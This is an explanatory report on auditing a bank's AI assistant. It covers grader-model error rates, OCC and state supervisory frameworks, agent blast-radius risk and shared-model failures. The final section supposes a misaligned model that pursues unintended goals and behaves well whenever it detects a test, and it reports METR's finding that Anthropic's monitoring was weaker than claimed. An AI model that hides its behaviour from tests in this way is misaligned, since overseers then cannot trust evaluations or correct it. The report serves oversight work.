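Paying people to read 20,000 conversations a month is expensive, so many developers use another language model to grade the answers. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched those of human experts in 85 percent of comparisons between two answers, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with each other in 81 percent. But when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65 percent of the time.

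Graders do worse when the question is hard. *JudgeBench* (Sijun Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested graders on pairs of answers, one of which was objectively wrong, and several leading models of the time did little better than guessing. *No Free Labels* (Michael Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on business and finance questions, among others, and found them much less reliable on questions they could not answer themselves. A weak grader given a reference answer written by a person agreed more closely with human experts than a strong grader did when given one written by a model.

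Today's models are far better than those in these studies, so their percentages are out of date. The auditor still has to measure the grader's errors, because even small ones can distort the result. Suppose 4 percent of the assistant's answers are wrong, and the grader flags 80 percent of the wrong answers and 5 percent of the right ones. It then flags 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.05, or 8 percent, of all answers, which is twice the true error rate, and 60 percent of the flagged answers are correct.

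If the auditor knows the grader's error rates, a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening in 1978 recovers the true rate:

(share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-flag rate) = (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.04

But those rates come from a sample that people have graded. If the 5 percent figure comes from 20 false flags among 400 correct answers, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3.1 to 7.6 percent. The assistant's true error rate could then be anywhere from about 0.5 to 6.4 percent, even if the automated grader scores a million conversations. More human grading would narrow this range.

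### What US supervisors have issued

The US agencies left generative AI and agents out of SR 26-2 because, as the OCC put it, they are "novel and rapidly evolving". As a result, the guidance can apply to only some of the models used in a single decision. If the bank used a language model to read payslips and passed the income figure to the loan model, the guidance would cover the loan model but not the language model.

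The agencies also said in April 2026 that they would issue a request for information on model risk management and banks' use of AI "in the near future". They do not appear to have published it by early December.

The Federal Reserve and two other US regulators have been asking banks about their use of advanced AI, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The article's sources say the questions include whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems.

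On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners with Bulletin 2026-54, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The name follows a recent executive order and refers to everything the agency previously called AI, so it does not imply superhuman ability. The OCC notes that it prepared the framework with the help of such systems and that a person reviewed and approved the text. Because SR 26-2 already covers other AI models, the framework is mainly relevant to generative models and agents. It has 16 components, grouped into six pillars:

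| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | It may move payment dates but not recommend new loans |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | A wrong date could make a borrower miss a payment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | The account system blocks access to other borrowers' records |
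| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named manager reviews its errors every week |
| Resilience | How the bank contains failures and keeps working | Staff can switch off date changes and handle them by phone |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | An auditor repeats the tests after each new version |

The OCC suggests that banks can classify systems by the consequences of failure, the authority given to the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors a bank could consider, including whether an action is reversible and how sensitive the data are.

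This is a better basis for deciding how closely to examine the assistant than the exposure and purpose tests in SR 26-2. The bank has given the assistant authority to act on thousands of accounts, but it might look immaterial under those tests because moving a payment date involves little money.

The framework distinguishes human-in-the-loop control, where a person approves each action beforehand, from human-on-the-loop control, where a person watches and can step in. If reading a conversation takes three minutes, checking all 20,000 would take 1,000 hours a month, the work of six or seven full-time employees. Checking only the conversations that lead to a date change, perhaps 2,000, would take 100 hours.

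The OCC considers some existing model risk management principles instructive but lets banks adapt them. Morrison Foerster explains that the scope, frequency and independence of the work may depend on the potential consequences, how fast the system changes, how much its answers vary and how much the bank relies on outside models. For the assistant, an annual validation would make little sense if the AI company updates the model every two months. A short test after each update, with a full review when the assistant gains a new capability, would be more useful.

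The OCC framework does not bind banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the agency set no new expectations and does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. If the bank agrees, an auditor can use the framework's questions as criteria, but should not describe a failure to meet them as a breach of OCC rules.

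### State examiners and Singapore

State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). In September 2026, their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a guide with questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and risk tiers. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes that the guide covers generative AI. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026) suggests that examiners may begin by asking where a bank uses AI. That can be hard to answer because vendors can add a language model to software the bank already uses, so the auditor should compare the bank's inventory with its contracts and software updates.

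Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts state attorneys general who want Congress to act on AI with federal banking agencies, which spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance.

In November 2025, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed a single set of risk management guidelines for all AI, including generative AI and agents, at all financial institutions. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. They would then apply controls in proportion to these ratings, in areas such as testing, fairness, human oversight and outside suppliers.

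In January 2026, another Singapore agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published a voluntary framework for agents in any industry. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and data before deployment and deciding which actions need a person's approval. Under this approach, the bank would have to justify letting the assistant move payment dates before testing how well it does so.

### Extending bank validation

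Bhattacharyya and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo keep the three parts of validation in SR 11-7 and add tests to each. The assessment of conceptual soundness also covers the choice of language model, the wording of its instructions and the settings that control randomness. Outcomes analysis includes checks for false statements and offensive language. The bank also monitors the system in use and periodically checks that its controls still work.

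This extension has practical advantages because banks already have validators, inventories and approval procedures. It works fairly well for an assistant that only answers questions, but less well for one that can act, because a good average score gives little protection against a single harmful action that affects thousands of accounts.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts a credit-risk formula to harmful actions by AI agents. Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money they would lose and the amount at risk. If a $10,000 loan has a 4% probability of default and the bank would lose 60% of the money, the expected loss is $240. Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, instead multiply the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius",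 meaning how far the harm spreads.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each month that a faulty update makes the assistant move payment dates without a request. The update affects 20,000 borrowers before anyone notices, and each mistake costs $40 in fees and staff time. The expected cost is $800 a month (0.001 × 20,000 × $40), but a faulty update would cost $800,000 when it happened. If the bank's software stopped the assistant after 200 changes, the cost would be at most $8,000. The auditor can test that limit without estimating how likely the faulty update is.

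Nagaraj and Lee also argue that only prevention works against irreversible harm, because monitoring detects it too late. Their proof assumes that no review can stop an irreversible action, and much of the conclusion follows from that assumption. But review can prevent harm if, for example, a person must approve each payment before it leaves the bank. The argument is stronger for agents that act faster than anyone can check their actions.

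Another risk is that many banks rent the same language model, so one fault could affect them all at once. Suppose 100 banks use assistants that each have a 1 percent chance of serious failure in a given month. If the failures are independent, about one assistant fails each month, and the chance of ten or more failing in the same month is below one in a million. If all the failures come from a fault in the shared model, the average number of failures is the same, but all 100 assistants fail together about once every eight years. An auditor who examines only one bank could miss this and find its risk acceptable. Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any one model in advance, but acknowledge that their numbers are only illustrative and that nobody has yet fitted the theory to real data.

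### The case for a different discipline

American Banker argues that records management, procurement, legal, internal audit, risk and compliance, as well as model risk managers, have to revise their assumptions to account for agents, which act without being asked. It suggests testing whether the bank can immediately name the person, rather than a committee, accountable for each agent in its critical processes.

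The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics warns more generally that supervisors create blind spots when they put different things in one category. Before the financial crisis, markets and regulators treated all AAA-rated debt as low-risk, whether corporate bonds or slices of repackaged mortgage securities. Calling both the loan model and the assistant "models" could create a similar blind spot if a bank then assumes that a validated agent is as predictable as a validated formula.

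By contrast, Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools for making sure that these systems operate safely. The two views can be reconciled by dividing the work. Validators are well placed to measure how often the assistant's answers are wrong, but they have no special expertise in account permissions, supplier contracts or emergency shutdowns. The bank can keep validation for the assistant's answers and give the rest to people who know those subjects, provided one named manager is responsible for the whole system. With the work divided, each team may assume that another has checked which actions the assistant can take.

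### Misalignment

None of the six categories covers misalignment, in which a capable model pursues goals its developers did not intend. A misaligned model could do harm without an attacker or an unusual input, so security and robustness tests could miss it. It might also behave well whenever it detects a test, so a good result would be weak evidence about its behaviour in use.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI, examined that claim in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on the training meant to give the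 models the right goals.

METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The loan bank's auditor could not repeat this work, because it requires access to the AI company's models, staff and internal records. The auditor can ask whether an independent group has reviewed the language model, which version it examined and what it could not see. The auditor can also limit what the assistant could do if the model misbehaved. A conclusion that depends on the model's limited capabilities may not hold for a more capable version, so the bank should not let its supplier switch the assistant to a new model automatically.
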